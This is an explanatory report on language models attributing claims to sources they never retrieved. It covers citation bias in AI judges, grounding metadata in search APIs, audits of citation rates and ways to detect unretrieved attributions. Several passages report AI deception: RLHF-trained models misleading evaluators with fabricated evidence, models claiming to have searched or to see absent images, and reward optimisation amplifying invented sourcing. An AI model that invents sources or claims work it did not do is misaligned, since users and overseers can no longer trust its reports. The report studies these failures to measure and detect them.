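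The wording of the citation mattered too. Placing "According to [source]" before the claim was one of the two riskiest formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author's name and a year was the safest for six. But the prestige of the invented paper's journal made no consistent difference.

The type of source seems to affect which of two conflicting claims a model chooses. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about a fictional person, place or organisation and measured how the probability of each answer changed when they added invented sources. Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked "No source available". Overall, the models preferred government sources, followed by newspapers and then individuals, but repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse that preference.

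The most direct evidence on a named agency comes from Qi and Lerman (2026), in *Confident but Conflicted*. They asked four models to rate 12 health claims on a seven-point scale of agreement, then challenged each rating with an opposing claim. They varied the supposed source in four steps, from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization (WHO), and the quality of the evidence in four more, from a small pilot study to a large randomised trial. Their measure of persuasion is

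TE = d · (s₁ − s₀) / (a · e)

where s₀ and s₁ are the ratings before and after the challenge, a and e are the levels of authority and evidence, and d is +1 or −1, so that movement towards the opposing claim counts as positive.

Average scores were close to zero on clearly false claims, such as that 5G signals break the bonds in human DNA, and Qi and Lerman call the models immune. But their plot of the raw ratings by source shows that the models moved one to two points towards the false claim when the source was the WHO.

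Dividing by a · e explains much of the discrepancy. A two-point shift scores 2/1 = 2 if the source is a Reddit user with a pilot study, but only 2/16 = 0.125 if it is the WHO with a randomised trial. The formula measures persuasion relative to the strength of the challenge, so a substantial shift in response to the WHO can look like almost none. Even so, a model that starts at "strongly disagree" and moves two points still somewhat disagrees.

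It is unknown whether these results carry over to phrases the model wrote itself. The basic process is the same, but in these experiments the researchers chose the source and the claim, often pairing them at random. When a model writes an attribution, it produces both itself, so it may name a familiar agency because it already has some memory of the claim. Chat training also teaches models to treat a user's text differently from their own. A better test would start the model's reply with "According to the WHO" and compare the accuracy of what follows with that of a reply without that opening.

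### From a biased reward to an invented source

A small preference in the reward can have a large effect on the chat model if training optimizes strongly for the reward. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting from the original model. With a penalty of weight k, the optimal model's probability for each answer is the original probability multiplied by e^(r/k), where r is the answer's reward, then rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to one.

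Suppose that naming a source adds 0.2 to the reward and changes nothing else, and that the original model names one in 10 per cent of its answers. With k = 1, the trained model would name one in about 12 per cent. With k = 0.1, the odds grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, and the share rises to about 45 per cent. These numbers are only an illustration, and real training rarely reaches the ideal solution, but they show that how much a model exploits a judge's bias depends on k as well as on the size of the bias.

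Zhou and colleagues warn that models may learn to exploit biased rewards in this way during training, but their benchmark measures bias in the judges and does not test models trained on their verdicts. The closest experiment is in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024). After RLHF, the models were better at convincing human evaluators who had limited time, but no better at the tasks. On questions about long passages, some answers defended a wrong choice with selective or fabricated evidence.

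This makes it credible that training on human approval can encourage invented support. But the evidence in that experiment concerned a passage supplied with the question, and a model could learn to invent details from a passage without learning to credit figures to an outside agency.

### Claims to have looked something up

A model can also claim to have consulted a source, as in "I checked UNEP's website", rather than only implying it with "According to UNEP". If the retrieval log is empty, that claim is false even if the figure is right. A judge who sees only the answer can't tell that the claim is false, and may well prefer the answer that seems to describe more work.

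OpenAI tested similar behaviour for its GPT-5 system card, the safety report that accompanied the model's release in August 2025. In one test, the company removed the images from questions about scientific charts and checked whether each model answered as though it could see them. The earlier model o3 did so nearly nine times in ten, and GPT-5 about one time in ten. OpenAI also tested both models with broken browsing tools, and GPT-5 again did better.

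The improvement suggests that developers can reduce false claims of access considerably. It doesn't show what caused those claims, because the two models differ in many ways besides their rewards. Describing a missing chart is also only roughly equivalent to claiming to have read a report, and both models are more than a year old.

The evidence that people and judges prefer authoritative-sounding answers is therefore much better than the evidence that this preference affects a chat model. Voters tend to choose answers with more linked citations, and an invented authority can lead a reward model to prefer the worse answer. Training on such rewards could plausibly make a model name agencies it has not consulted, but nobody seems to have shown this. Developers could test it by training two copies of a model with rewards that differ only in how they treat named sources, then counting how often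 each copy attributes a claim to a source it never retrieved.

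## Why is the source panel empty when the text names sources?

When an answer includes "According to the UN Environment Programme" but the source panel is empty, the application is often working correctly. The model writes the agency's name as part of the answer, while the application builds the panel from separate data that only a search produces.

Suppose the food-waste question goes to an assistant built on Google's Gemini, with the search tool switched on. Google's guide for app developers describes the steps. The model determines whether a search would improve its answer. If so, it writes one or more queries, perhaps "household food waste tonnes worldwide", and runs them on Google Search. It then processes the results and writes a reply. Google sends the app this reply with a block of structured data called grounding metadata.

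Google's reference page *GroundingMetadata* defines the fields in this block. `webSearchQueries` holds the search queries, and `groundingChunks` lists web pages with their addresses, titles and domains. Each entry in `groundingSupports` marks where a passage of the reply starts and ends and gives the positions of the supporting pages in that list. In the food-waste answer, one entry might connect the sentence about 631 million tonnes to a page on UNEP's website.

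The app still has to display this data. Google tells developers to show web sources both inline and in a list, but developers write the code for this themselves. One easy mistake is to treat the passage positions as character counts, when Google measures them in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Symbols such as ° and letters such as ü normally take two bytes each. In one of Google's examples, a sentence about the weather in Chicago has 121 characters but spans 129 bytes, because it contains eight degree signs. An app that made this mistake would put the link eight places too late. In *Issue with Inline Citations from Google Search Grounding*, a developer complained that links landed on the wrong line of some German football results, and the "ü" in "Düsseldorf" may be part of the reason.

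OpenAI and Anthropic arrange source data differently. OpenAI returns a record of each search or page opening, followed by the text and its annotations, which give the address, title and location of each cited page. The annotations cover only the most relevant pages, so developers have to request a separate list to see every page the model consulted. Anthropic's *Web search tool* describes a response with separate blocks for the query, the results and the text. A cited text block also includes up to 150 characters from the page.

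| What the app needs | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | `webSearchQueries` | `web_search_call` | `server_tool_use` |
| Pages | `groundingChunks` | `sources`, on request | `web_search_tool_result` |
| Links between text and pages | `groundingSupports` | `url_citation` annotations | `citations` on blocks of text |

### Names in the text and pages in the panel

None of these fields records which organisations the text names. One of Google's examples is a reply about Spain winning Euro 2024, with two pages listed as "aljazeera.com" and "uefa.com". If the model had begun its reply with "According to FIFA", the page list could have been the same. The documented process does not compare names in the text with the pages in the list.

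The text can name a source that is missing from the panel even when the panel lists others. An assistant might open a newspaper article about UNEP's report and write "according to UNEP", and the panel would list the newspaper. People often cite reports second-hand like this, and the attribution may well be correct, but it is still an unretrieved attribution because the assistant never opened the report.

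A model may even describe a search for which the metadata shows no query. In the thread *How to tell if a web search actually happened when using Grounding with Web Search*, the user porBulerias complained that Gemini 2.0 Flash's replies described visits to websites although the query field was usually empty. But porBulerias also found pages in the page list, so an empty query field does not prove that no search took place. Another user said that Gemini sometimes falsely claimed to have searched, but called this rare and could not reproduce it.

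### Four reasons for an empty panel

The simplest reason is that the model didn't search. All three companies let the model decide whether to search, at least in their main interfaces. Anthropic says its model Claude searches for current statistics but answers questions about established facts directly. A question about household food waste could fall into either group. If Gemini doesn't search, the response contains no grounding metadata, according to Google's guide. The app then has nothing to put in the panel, but the model can still write "according to UNEP" from memory.

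Sometimes the model searches but gets nothing usable, and it may then answer from memory. In Anthropic's system, a search with no matches returns an empty list, while a failed search, such as one that exceeds a rate limit, returns an error. The overall response still has a success code, so an app that checks only that code will miss the error. Google also lists low source relevance as one reason metadata may be missing.

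The panel may also be empty because the metadata for pages the model used was lost before reaching the app. The evidence is mainly complaints on Google's developer forum. These are users' own accounts and diagnoses, so they show that the problem is plausible but not how common it is.

In *`groundingChunks` Missing from `groundingMetadata` in Gemini Responses*, a developer reported that all grounding metadata disappeared on 8 April 2026, though it had been there the day before. The same thing happened with four Gemini models. One response listed 5,372 tokens of tool use but no queries, pages or links.

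The developer said that the model was inventing news stories because search results weren't reaching it. The token counts cast some doubt on that explanation. Of the request's 7,290 tokens, 5,372 were counted under `toolUsePromptTokenCount`, a name that suggests they were text added to the model's prompt. Some search material may therefore have reached the model, although the count doesn't show what the material was or whether it was useful.

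Another user reported a similar problem with File Search, a tool that retrieves passages from a store of files. From about 1 June 2026, one Gemini model usually gave correct answers that seemed to draw on the store, but the grounding metadata was empty. The response's token count again included tool tokens. A second Gemini model returned full metadata for the same request, and reverting the user's app to an older version didn't fix the problem. If the files were private, the first model could hardly have learned their contents in training, so this is one of the better examples of a model apparently retrieving passages but the metadata being lost.

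A correct answer is weaker evidence that a model searched when the information is public. In an older complaint, *Search Grounding metadata is empty even when search was performed*, ivan_b estimated that metadata was missing from about 20 per cent of calls to a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from about 60 per cent when the prompt asked for JSON, a structured data format. ivan_b took correct, recent information as a sign that the model had searched. However, the test question asked for the date of the next total solar eclipse in the United States, which astronomers calculate decades ahead and the model could easily have known from training.

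Later posts in the thread provide stronger evidence. The same user found that the queries were always present, but the pages and links went missing when the reply was only a code block. Someone else posted a response in which two passages pointed to the first and second pages in a list that did not exist. Those references are hard to explain unless the system had found some pages and then lost the list. *Grounding metadata (grounding_chunks/grounding_supports) empty when using structured output with google_search tool* describes a request for art exhibitions in Honolulu that produced ten queries but no pages. The user got round the problem by making two requests, one for the citations and another to put the answer into the required format.

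Finally, the interface may leave out sources even when the data is complete. A developer may never write the code for a panel, or may choose a product that doesn't supply citations. Anthropic's Managed Agents, for example, have web search on by default but without citations. Two interfaces to the same company's models can also show different lists of sources. In *Getting the real sources from API*, a user noticed that ChatGPT displayed sources missing from the annotations OpenAI sent to developers.

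The raw response can help a developer tell these causes apart:

| Cause | Queries | Pages | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | None | None | No searches or tool tokens counted |
| Nothing usable found | Usually present | Empty list or error | Some responses count searches or tool tokens |
| Metadata lost | Present or missing | Missing | Tool tokens counted, or text linked to pages that aren't in the list |
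| Interface leaves sources out | Present | Present | Links in the response but not on the screen |

Real responses can be harder to classify. In March 2026, a user in the thread that ivan_b started asked Gemini for the address of Red Rooster, a restaurant in Harlem. The response contained an address and five search queries but no source pages. The search may have found nothing useful, or the metadata may have gone missing, and the user complained that there was no way to tell which. Someone using an ordinary chat assistant has even less information, because they see only what appears on the screen.

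### An audit of 13,929 answers

The largest study of these gaps, *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* by Strauss and colleagues, examined 13,929 answers given in March and April 2025 on Search Arena, the public comparison site. The answers came from 11 search-enabled models in Google's Gemini, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Perplexity's Sonar families.

The researchers treated every page in a model's search log as one it had visited. They counted a citation only if the text contained a link or a numbered reference to one of those pages. This excluded hallucinated citations, which are numbers such as [13] that match no source in the log, and ungrounded citations, which are web addresses missing from the log, though the pages may exist.

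When a model writes "according to UNEP" without retrieving anything from UNEP, the attribution resembles an ungrounded citation, except that it gives no address to look up. The audit didn't count names in running prose, so it can't show how often these models credited agencies without retrieving anything from them. An answer labelled "no citation" may still have shown the reader an ungrounded link.

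Overall, 15.6 per cent of answers had no pages in their logs, and 30 per cent had no valid citation. Gemini had no logged pages for 34 per cent of its answers and no citation for 92 per cent. GPT-4o had no logged pages for 24 per cent and no citation for 25 per cent. On questions about health and relationships, Gemini gave no citation in 94 per cent of answers and GPT-4o in 26 per cent. Sonar typically visited about ten pages and cited three or four.

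Strauss and colleagues also measured an "attribution gap", the number of pages a model visited minus the number it cited. Many answers have no gap, so the researchers modelled the chance of having one separately from its size:

E[gap] = P(gap > 0) × E[gap | gap > 0]

For a typical question about current affairs, with five search results and an answer of 2,089 characters, Gemini had a 70.3 per cent chance of leaving at least one page uncited and an expected gap of 3.04 pages. That works out to about 4.3 uncited pages when there was a gap (3.04 divided by 0.703). Sonar almost always had a gap, and its expected gap was 3.12 pages. GPT-4o's expected gap was 0.18 pages.

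The attribution gap measures whether websites get credit for pages that a model uses, while the problem here is almost the opposite: the model credits sources it never opened. A model that opens no pages and attributes its claims to five agencies from memory has a gap of zero, so this measure misses the problem.

Strauss and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's gap is tiny because OpenAI removed most uncited pages from the logs, which would make the model appear to cite nearly everything it read. In support, they found that 7 per cent of GPT-4o's citations were missing from its logs. The logs may have omitted pages the model visited, or the model may have reproduced the addresses from memory.

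This filtering also casts doubt on the finding that GPT-4o did no search for 24 per cent of answers. If a log lists only cited pages, it will show no search when the model searched but cited nothing. That would explain why the share of answers with no logged pages is almost the same as the share with no citations. According to OpenAI's current documentation, the specialised search models in its Chat Completions interface always search before answering. If this was also true of the GPT-4o search models in 2025, most of the 24 per cent reflects incomplete logs.

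### Where did Gemini's links go?

The 92 per cent figure for Gemini includes the 34 per cent of answers with no logged pages. These could not contain a valid citation, because a citation had to match a page in the log. Another 58 per cent of answers had logged pages but no citation in the text.

Google's format would produce this pattern because Gemini normally returns plain text to the app, with the links held separately in `groundingSupports`. A count of links in the text would miss them even if the app later displayed every one.

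Visitors to Search Arena probably saw some of Gemini's links. Miroyan and colleagues obtained the answers through the companies' APIs and displayed them with clickable inline citations. They had to turn the citations off for Gemini 2.5 Pro in the general-purpose arena, which implies that the model normally had them.

Another result from the audit is easier to understand if Gemini's links were missing from the count. Strauss and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same question and estimated how many extra citations each model gave for each extra page it visited. The estimates ranged from 0.19 to 0.45, and a Gemini Flash model was near the top with about 0.43. This is surprising for a family with no citations in 92 per cent of its answers. But the calculation used the difference between two models' citations:

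Δc = c_Gemini − c_opponent

When Gemini's count is zero, Δc depends entirely on the opponent's count. The high score may therefore depend more on how the other models cited their pages than on Gemini.

The most likely explanation for the 58 per cent is that the audit checked the text for links, while Google kept them in the metadata. This is an inference, but researchers could check it by recounting Gemini's citations from `groundingSupports`, since the conversations are public.

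Links stored elsewhere would not explain the 34 per cent of answers with no pages in the log. Some of those answers may have come from memory, and others may have lost their metadata. ivan_b's complaint concerned a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the audit included an experimental version of the same model with the same March 2025 date in its name.

Google now lists the Gemini 2.5 models as deprecated, and no one seems to have repeated the audit on their replacements. Plagiarism Today's *Why You Can't Fact-Check AI* describes a much smaller test of six chatbots, without giving their versions. When asked how the Enlightenment had changed views of authorship and creativity, Copilot and Perplexity gave citations, but ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini gave none. Two earlier prompts about the news had been designed to produce many citations. This fits the idea that assistants search for news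 and answer general questions from memory, though a single question can't establish a rate.

Gemini offered a "Double Check" button, which ran a Google search after the answer was complete and added links to pages that agreed or disagreed with it. An interface can therefore show sources that the model never used to write the answer.

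## How often does it happen?

No published study appears to give a general rate for unretrieved attributions. To measure one, researchers would need a large sample of ordinary answers, a list of every organisation and report named in them, and the retrieval log for each answer. Strauss and colleagues had search logs but counted links rather than named sources. Two other studies come closer. One counts attribution phrases in real conversations, but without data on what the assistant retrieved. The other counts named sources in answers written with search switched off, but covers only Canadian news.

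### Attribution phrases in real conversations

Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, searched real conversations for appeals to research, reports, experts or other outside authorities. The conversations came from two public collections, one of chats that people had shared from ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity, and one of ChatGPT conversations whose users had agreed to their release. The main sample was 368,644 answers in which the assistant made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user responded to it.

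Of these answers, 117,715 (31.9 per cent) contained attribution language, and only 5,372 (1.46 per cent) came with a link or stored source that someone could open. Even if all 5,372 contained attribution language, at least 95 per cent of the answers with such language had no source in the record.

Neither percentage measures how often a model attributes a claim to a source it never retrieved. A program found the phrases by matching word patterns, and a person who checked about 20 of its finds accepted only 67 per cent of them. Correcting for this lowers the 31.9 per cent to about 21, but because the check was so small, Biswas and Lin give a range of 14 to 27. They don't know how many phrases the program missed. The program also counts "research suggests", which names nobody, and would presumably count an answer that summarises a report the user had pasted in. Most importantly, a saved conversation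 can omit the source panel, so a record with no sources doesn't prove that the assistant retrieved nothing.

Perplexity's saved conversations are more informative because they have fields for sources. The researchers searched these more strictly for citation-like phrases and found them in 10.3 per cent of answers. Of those, 39.8 per cent had no link or stored source, which is 4.1 per cent of all Perplexity answers. This figure is not a reliable rate for the product. Some of the conversations without sources have probably lost their source data, since Perplexity's models typically visited about ten pages per answer in the audit by Strauss and colleagues.

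### Canadian news from memory

For *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) of McGill University tested eight models with search switched off, so any outlet a model credited with a claim was one it had not retrieved. They collected 2,267 prominent Canadian news stories from January 2024 to February 2026 and turned each headline into a question, such as why Rachel Notley had stepped down as leader of Alberta's NDP. They put the questions to a cheaper model and a flagship from each of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

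A language model sorted the 18,134 answers by how they referred to sources. It separated "According to CBC" from advice to look at CBC's website and from vague phrases such as "Canadian media reported". A second language model repeated the sorting, and its results largely matched the first model's (a weighted kappa of 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Most answers named no source. On stories from before their training cutoffs, the models showed at least partial knowledge in 74 per cent of answers, and 92 per cent of those answers gave no source. Across all 18,134 answers, the models named a news outlet as the source of a claim 761 times, or about four times per hundred answers.

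The rate varied widely between companies. Grok, xAI's model, produced 95 per cent of the 761 attributions, and its cheaper version named a source in 20 per cent of its answers. The other three companies' models produced roughly 40 attributions in about 13,600 answers. Claude's cheaper version named a source in under 1 per cent of answers, and Gemini's gave no source at all in 97 per cent.

Besides news outlets, the models cited 807 other bodies a total of 2,249 times, mostly government agencies such as Statistics Canada and the Bank of Canada, polling firms and other institutions. These are the closest equivalents to UNEP in the food-waste answer. Bridgman and Owen don't say how many of these mentions credited the body with a claim and how many only recommended it. If all of them did credit the body, the total would be about 17 per hundred answers, so the rate for this set of questions is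 between 4 and 17.

The audit didn't check whether the models named the right sources, such as whether CBC had reported the claims they credited to it. There is some reason for doubt, since the coding model judged only 37 per cent of the cheaper models' knowledgeable answers accurate, and 48 per cent of the flagships'. These percentages are rough because the two coding models agreed much less well on accuracy (0.49).

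Invention was more obvious in answers to questions about news from after the training cutoff. ChatGPT's cheaper model gave a substantive answer to 72 per cent of these questions, and 69 per cent of those answers were inaccurate. When Bridgman and Owen asked about Calgary's water crisis of June 2024, which began with a burst water main, the model described flash flooding and overwhelmed storm drains. Crediting such an account to CBC would be a false attribution, but Bridgman and Owen don't report how often that happened in their audit.

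### Why models usually name nobody

One study found that 92 per cent of knowledgeable answers named no source, while another found attribution language in 31.9 per cent of answers in real conversations. These figures don't necessarily conflict, because the studies counted different things and the questions differed. Bridgman and Owen also told every model to "Be concise", and a source is easy to leave out of a short answer.

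The form of news writing may also matter. A CBC report on a politician's resignation rarely says "according to CBC", while a report on food waste usually credits its figures to the agency that published them. If models imitate both kinds of text, they should name a source less often when recounting events than when giving statistics. The larger count for agencies and pollsters than for newsrooms fits this explanation, although the audit was not designed to test it.

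When the models mentioned an outlet, it was usually because they couldn't answer. They recommended outlets 6,845 times, nine times as often as they credited one with a claim, and Claude made 71 per cent of those recommendations. The published percentages imply the same pattern. On stories from before the cutoff, 18 per cent of all answers mentioned a source, but only 8 per cent of the knowledgeable ones did, so about 46 per cent of the rest must have. Recommending the Globe and Mail is not an unretrieved attribution, because it doesn't credit the newspaper with anything.

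These results come from the companies' programming interfaces, and chat apps may add their own instructions. Bridgman and Owen tried five of the questions by hand in the ChatGPT and Claude apps, and none of the ten answers named a Canadian outlet as its source. Ten answers are too few to be conclusive, but they provide no evidence that the apps name sources more often.

### What a request for sources changes

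In a second experiment, Bridgman and Owen switched search on and asked the four cheaper models about 140 articles that seven Canadian outlets had published in February 2026. When they asked an ordinary question about the topic, 52 per cent of answers linked to a Canadian news site and 28 per cent named a Canadian source in the text. Only between 1 and 16 per cent of answers named the outlet that had published the article.

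The researchers also asked questions that named the outlet, such as one about "the Toronto Star's recent reporting", and added "Please cite your sources." The models then named the outlet in 74 to 97 per cent of answers. They only had to repeat a name already in the question, though the brief presents the result as proof that models can credit their sources when prompted.

| Model | Linked to a Canadian news site, ordinary question (%) | Linked to one, outlet named and sources requested (%) | Named the outlet, same prompt (%) |
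|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 29 | 59 | 86 |
| Claude | 66 | 64 | 97 |
| Gemini | 69 | 69 | 95 |
| Grok | 45 | 91 | 74 |

The fuller prompt roughly doubled the share of ChatGPT and Grok answers with a Canadian link. It made almost no difference to links for Claude and Gemini, though nearly every answer named the outlet. At least 33 per cent of Claude's answers, 27 per cent of ChatGPT's and 26 per cent of Gemini's named the outlet without linking to any Canadian news site (the share naming the outlet minus the share with a Canadian link). In some of these answers, the model may only have said that it could not find the Star's article, since the count included any mention of the name. Still, asking for sources can evidently produce more names without more links.

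Without search, a model asked for sources can only decline or recall something. *MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) shows what one model recalls. Sun and Peng built a program that uses Claude Sonnet 5 to search the scientific literature for a material's magnetic order, the pattern in which the magnetic moments of its atoms line up. They compared the program with the same model working from memory and with the same model given the abstracts from a single search. Each version answered six times for each of 18 materials and had to support every magnetic order it reported with citations.

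Sun and Peng scored the citations from 0 to 1 for what they call citation integrity. A citation scores 1 if it identifies a real paper whose abstract supports the claim. If any paper cited for an order does not exist, has been retracted, comes from a suspect publisher or has an abstract that contradicts the claim, the whole order scores 0.

| Condition | Citation integrity | 95% interval | Orders whose cited titles led to no paper (%) | Abstracts that contradicted the claim |
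|---|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 0.425 | 0.281 to 0.564 | 25 | 21 of 122 |
| One search | 0.812 | 0.754 to 0.861 | 2 | 65 of 1,274 |
| Full search program | 0.867 | 0.825 to 0.909 | 0 | 36 of 550 |

A single search brought most of the improvement, and the full program's further gain was within the margin of uncertainty. The last column, which matters as much as the invented titles, covers citations of real papers with readable abstracts. The abstract contradicted the claim 17 per cent of the time when the model worked from memory, 5 per cent after one search and 7 per cent with the full program. Anyone who checked only that the paper existed would have accepted these citations. The food-waste answer contains the same kind of mistake, as it credits a real publisher with a report that doesn't contain the figure.

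The measurement has some weaknesses. Sun and Peng excluded 42 citations made from memory because their titles were too close to those of real papers to reject but too different to accept. A language model classified whether each abstract supported the claim, and it misclassified 8 of 31 difficult cases that the researchers had labelled by hand. The 17 per cent figure is based on only 21 contradictions, with an interval from 9 to 26 per cent.

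Newer models seem to do better on this literature from memory. On the study's total score, which also covers whether the magnetic order is correct and detailed, Sonnet 5 scored 0.548 from memory and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.805. Opus 5.5 did about as well from memory as with the full search program, where it scored 0.831. But citations make up only 15 per cent of the total. Even a perfect citation score would account for about a third of the gain over Sonnet 5, so most of the improvement comes from getting the magnetic orders right, not from citing the right papers.

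All of this evidence concerns scientific papers cited in a form with a field for citations. The 25 per cent figure can't be applied to running prose, where an assistant may mention an agency in passing without being asked for a citation. It is more relevant when a user asks an assistant without search, "What's your source for that?"

### Assistants that can search

Most assistants with search provide links when told to. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026. They wrote 2,100 multiple-choice questions about each day's BBC News reports in six languages, told each chatbot to cite any sources it consulted, and collected 12,600 answers. The share of a chatbot's answers with at least one link ranged from 84.7 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro to 98.3 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

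Chatbots that gave more links were not consistently more accurate. GPT-5 ranked second for links but fifth for accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro ranked last for links but third for accuracy. The rank correlation between links and accuracy was 0.31, which is not statistically significant, though with six chatbots only a very strong correlation would be.

Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. In 581 cases, the chatbot had found nothing useful, or not enough. In 123, it had relied on its own reasoning or prior beliefs instead of what it had found. In another 67, it had attached a fact to the wrong person, organisation or place. That last group is the closest to false attribution and makes up about 0.5 per cent of all answers.

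The true rate of hallucinated authority could be higher than this, because the researchers looked for causes only among the wrong answers. They would have missed a chatbot that guessed correctly and then attached a suitable link. Such guesses were quite possible, since accuracy with search switched off was still between 51 and 61 per cent, even though the events had happened after the models' training. Picking one of the five options at random would be right 20 per cent of the time.

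Every question in the audit came from a BBC article, yet Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini never linked to the BBC. GPT-5 did so in 0.2 per cent of answers and Grok 4 in 28.5 per cent. Suzgun and colleagues attribute much of the difference to the BBC's restrictions on automated access, which some companies probably respect more than others. If one of the first three models had written "according to the BBC", it would probably have been crediting the BBC for information it had retrieved from another source. The audit counted web addresses, not names, so it can't show whether any of them did this.

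The broadest assessment of the sourcing that readers see is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Professional journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries judged answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages (EBU, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, 2025). According to Advanced Television's *Study* (2025), 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or incorrect attributions.

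The 31 per cent includes missing attributions, which are nearly the opposite of hallucinated authority, so the share of answers with a seriously wrong or misleading source could be well below that. But the journalists were judging the finished answer, so they would have had no reason to object to a correct attribution to a report that the assistant had never opened.

Gemini also had the highest share of answers with significant problems of any kind. In its press release, EBU (2025) puts that share at 76 per cent, more than double that of the other assistants, and attributes this largely to poor sourcing. It also reports some improvement since an earlier BBC study. The assistants tested are now at least a year old, so the ranking may well have changed.

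### Invented references in published documents

People copy some invented sources into documents, where they remain long after the conversation ends. Zhao and colleagues estimate that papers added to four large scientific repositories in 2025 contained 146,932 references to non-existent works. They measured the trend up to August and assumed it continued for the rest of the year.

The researchers first looked up each title in two large indexes of academic work, which matched 95.1 per cent of the references. They then used a language model to remove entries that did not look like academic references and to help repair badly extracted titles, which left 1.54 per cent unmatched. They searched for these in Google Scholar. The estimate counts only the rise in the unmatched share since chat assistants became common.

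| Repository | Estimated share of references invented, August 2025 (%) |
|---|---|
| SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities) | 1.91 |
| arXiv (mathematics, physics and computing) | 0.39 |
| PubMed Central (published biomedical papers) | 0.27 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 0.21 |

These rates are far below those in experiments where a model lists references on demand. Zhao and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 to 2025 in which models invented 19.9 to 91.4 per cent of the references. The high and low rates can both be true, because authors find many of their references without a model and presumably delete some of the invented ones. The invented references were also spread thinly across papers. Papers with a few unmatched references among many genuine ones increased much faster than papers in which at least half were unmatched, which became only slightly more common.

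The audit probably undercounts false references of the kind it looked for, because it counts any real title as valid, whether or not the work supports the claim. Its coverage of hallucinated authority is worse. The step that removed non-academic entries would have removed many government and agency reports, so "UNEP, *Global Kitchen Waste Atlas*" might never have been counted. The audit also does not cover names in the body of a paper.

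Checks before publication catch only some of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 per cent of those in arXiv submissions get past its moderators. They also checked the later journal versions of 2,241 biology preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3 per cent of the invented references remained.

Invented sources have also reached courts and governments. In *Mata v. Avianca*, an example used by Biswas and Lin, a US federal court sanctioned lawyers in 2023 for submitting fictitious court decisions generated by an AI system. Zhao and colleagues point to invented sources in government policy reports. They expect the problem to be more common outside science, because scientific papers are unusually well indexed, follow firm citation rules and go through several rounds of review. This is plausible but untested. The method requires a nearly complete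 index to check each title against, and none exists for the reports of ministries, agencies and international bodies.

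## How can it be detected with a record of what was retrieved?

With a complete retrieval log for an answer, an auditor can check whether the assistant opened the report it names. This doesn't require a complete index of agency reports, which doesn't exist. The auditor finds each attribution in the answer, identifies the organisation or document it names, and looks for that source in the log. If the source is there, the auditor reads the logged page to see whether it supports the claim.

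### Finding the attributions

Computational linguists call the first step attribution extraction, and they were working on it for news stories years before chat assistants became common. Pareti (2012) presented a database of more than 9,800 attributions, and Pareti (2016) followed it with PARC 3.0, a corpus of about 20,000. Each attribution in the corpus has three labelled parts: the source, the cue that links the source to the claim, and the content, which is the claim itself. The food-waste sentence splits like this:

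- Source: "a 2023 report by the UN Environment Programme"
- Cue: "According to"
- Content: "households worldwide waste about 631 million tonnes of food a year"

In a test of the scheme, annotators agreed closely on which words belonged to each part and satisfactorily on which passages contained an attribution. Researchers can use labels like these to train software that tags each word of a new text as part of a source, a cue, a content or none of them. *Assessing Partisan Traits of News Text Attributions* (2019) describes the cue as typically a verb, such as "said" or "argued". A program that looked only for verbs would miss "according to", the most important cue here.

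Some attributions, such as "researchers say", don't name a source, so an auditor can't check them against a log of what was retrieved. They are best left out of the count, because counting them as matched would make the assistant look better than it is, and counting them as unmatched would make it look worse. The auditor therefore needs to separate named sources from unnamed ones. *FactAppeal* (2025), a labelling scheme for news text, marks this distinction, as well as whether a claim appeals to a source at all.

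Tools built for links are of limited use when a model names a source without linking to it. The parser in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) pairs each claim in a report with its links, numbered references and footnotes. It relies on the report's formatting, so it doesn't need a language model. If a citation comes at the end of a passage, the parser applies it to all the preceding sentences that have none. But it can't recognise "According to UNEP" as a citation if there is no link or other marker. To find such attributions, an auditor would need an extractor trained on corpora like PARC 3.0. Its accuracy on chat answers would need separate testing because journalists wrote the training text.

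### Matching names to the log

Matching is easy when citations have identifiers. *Wayfinder* (2026), a system that learns from an agent's citations which resources to search, keeps a document only if the agent cited it and a tool returned it:

C = {d : id(d) ∈ I and d ∈ D₁ ∪ D₂ ∪ …}

Here I is the set of identifiers the agent cited, and D₁, D₂ and so on are the sets of documents its tool calls returned. An identifier that matches no returned document is discarded, which removes invented documents.

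A name in prose has no identifier, so the auditor first has to work out which organisation or document it refers to. "UNEP", "the UN Environment Programme" and "the UN's environment agency" all refer to the same body, and a list of names and web domains can match most such variants. Documents are harder to match because editions of a report often share a title. *AgentHeal* (2026), a benchmark for web agents that run into access barriers, sensibly treats a copy of the right version as equal to the original. It accepts another version only if the agent could not access any copy of the right one, names the version it used and admits that it differs. By this rule, the 2021 edition of the Food Waste Index doesn't match an attribution to the 2024 edition, even though UNEP published both.

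Once each attribution is either matched or unmatched, the unretrieved share is

U = unmatched attributions / all attributions

Suppose an assistant with search writes a briefing on food waste that attributes eight claims to organisations. The retrieval log contains a page from the named organisation for five of the claims, only a news article quoting the organisation for one, and nothing relevant for the other two.

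| Attributions | In the log | Second-hand sourcing accepted | Second-hand sourcing rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A page from the named body | Matched | Matched |
| 1 | Only a news article quoting the body | Matched | Unmatched |
| 2 | Nothing relevant | Unmatched | Unmatched |
| Unretrieved share | | 2/8 = 25% | 3/8 = 37.5% |

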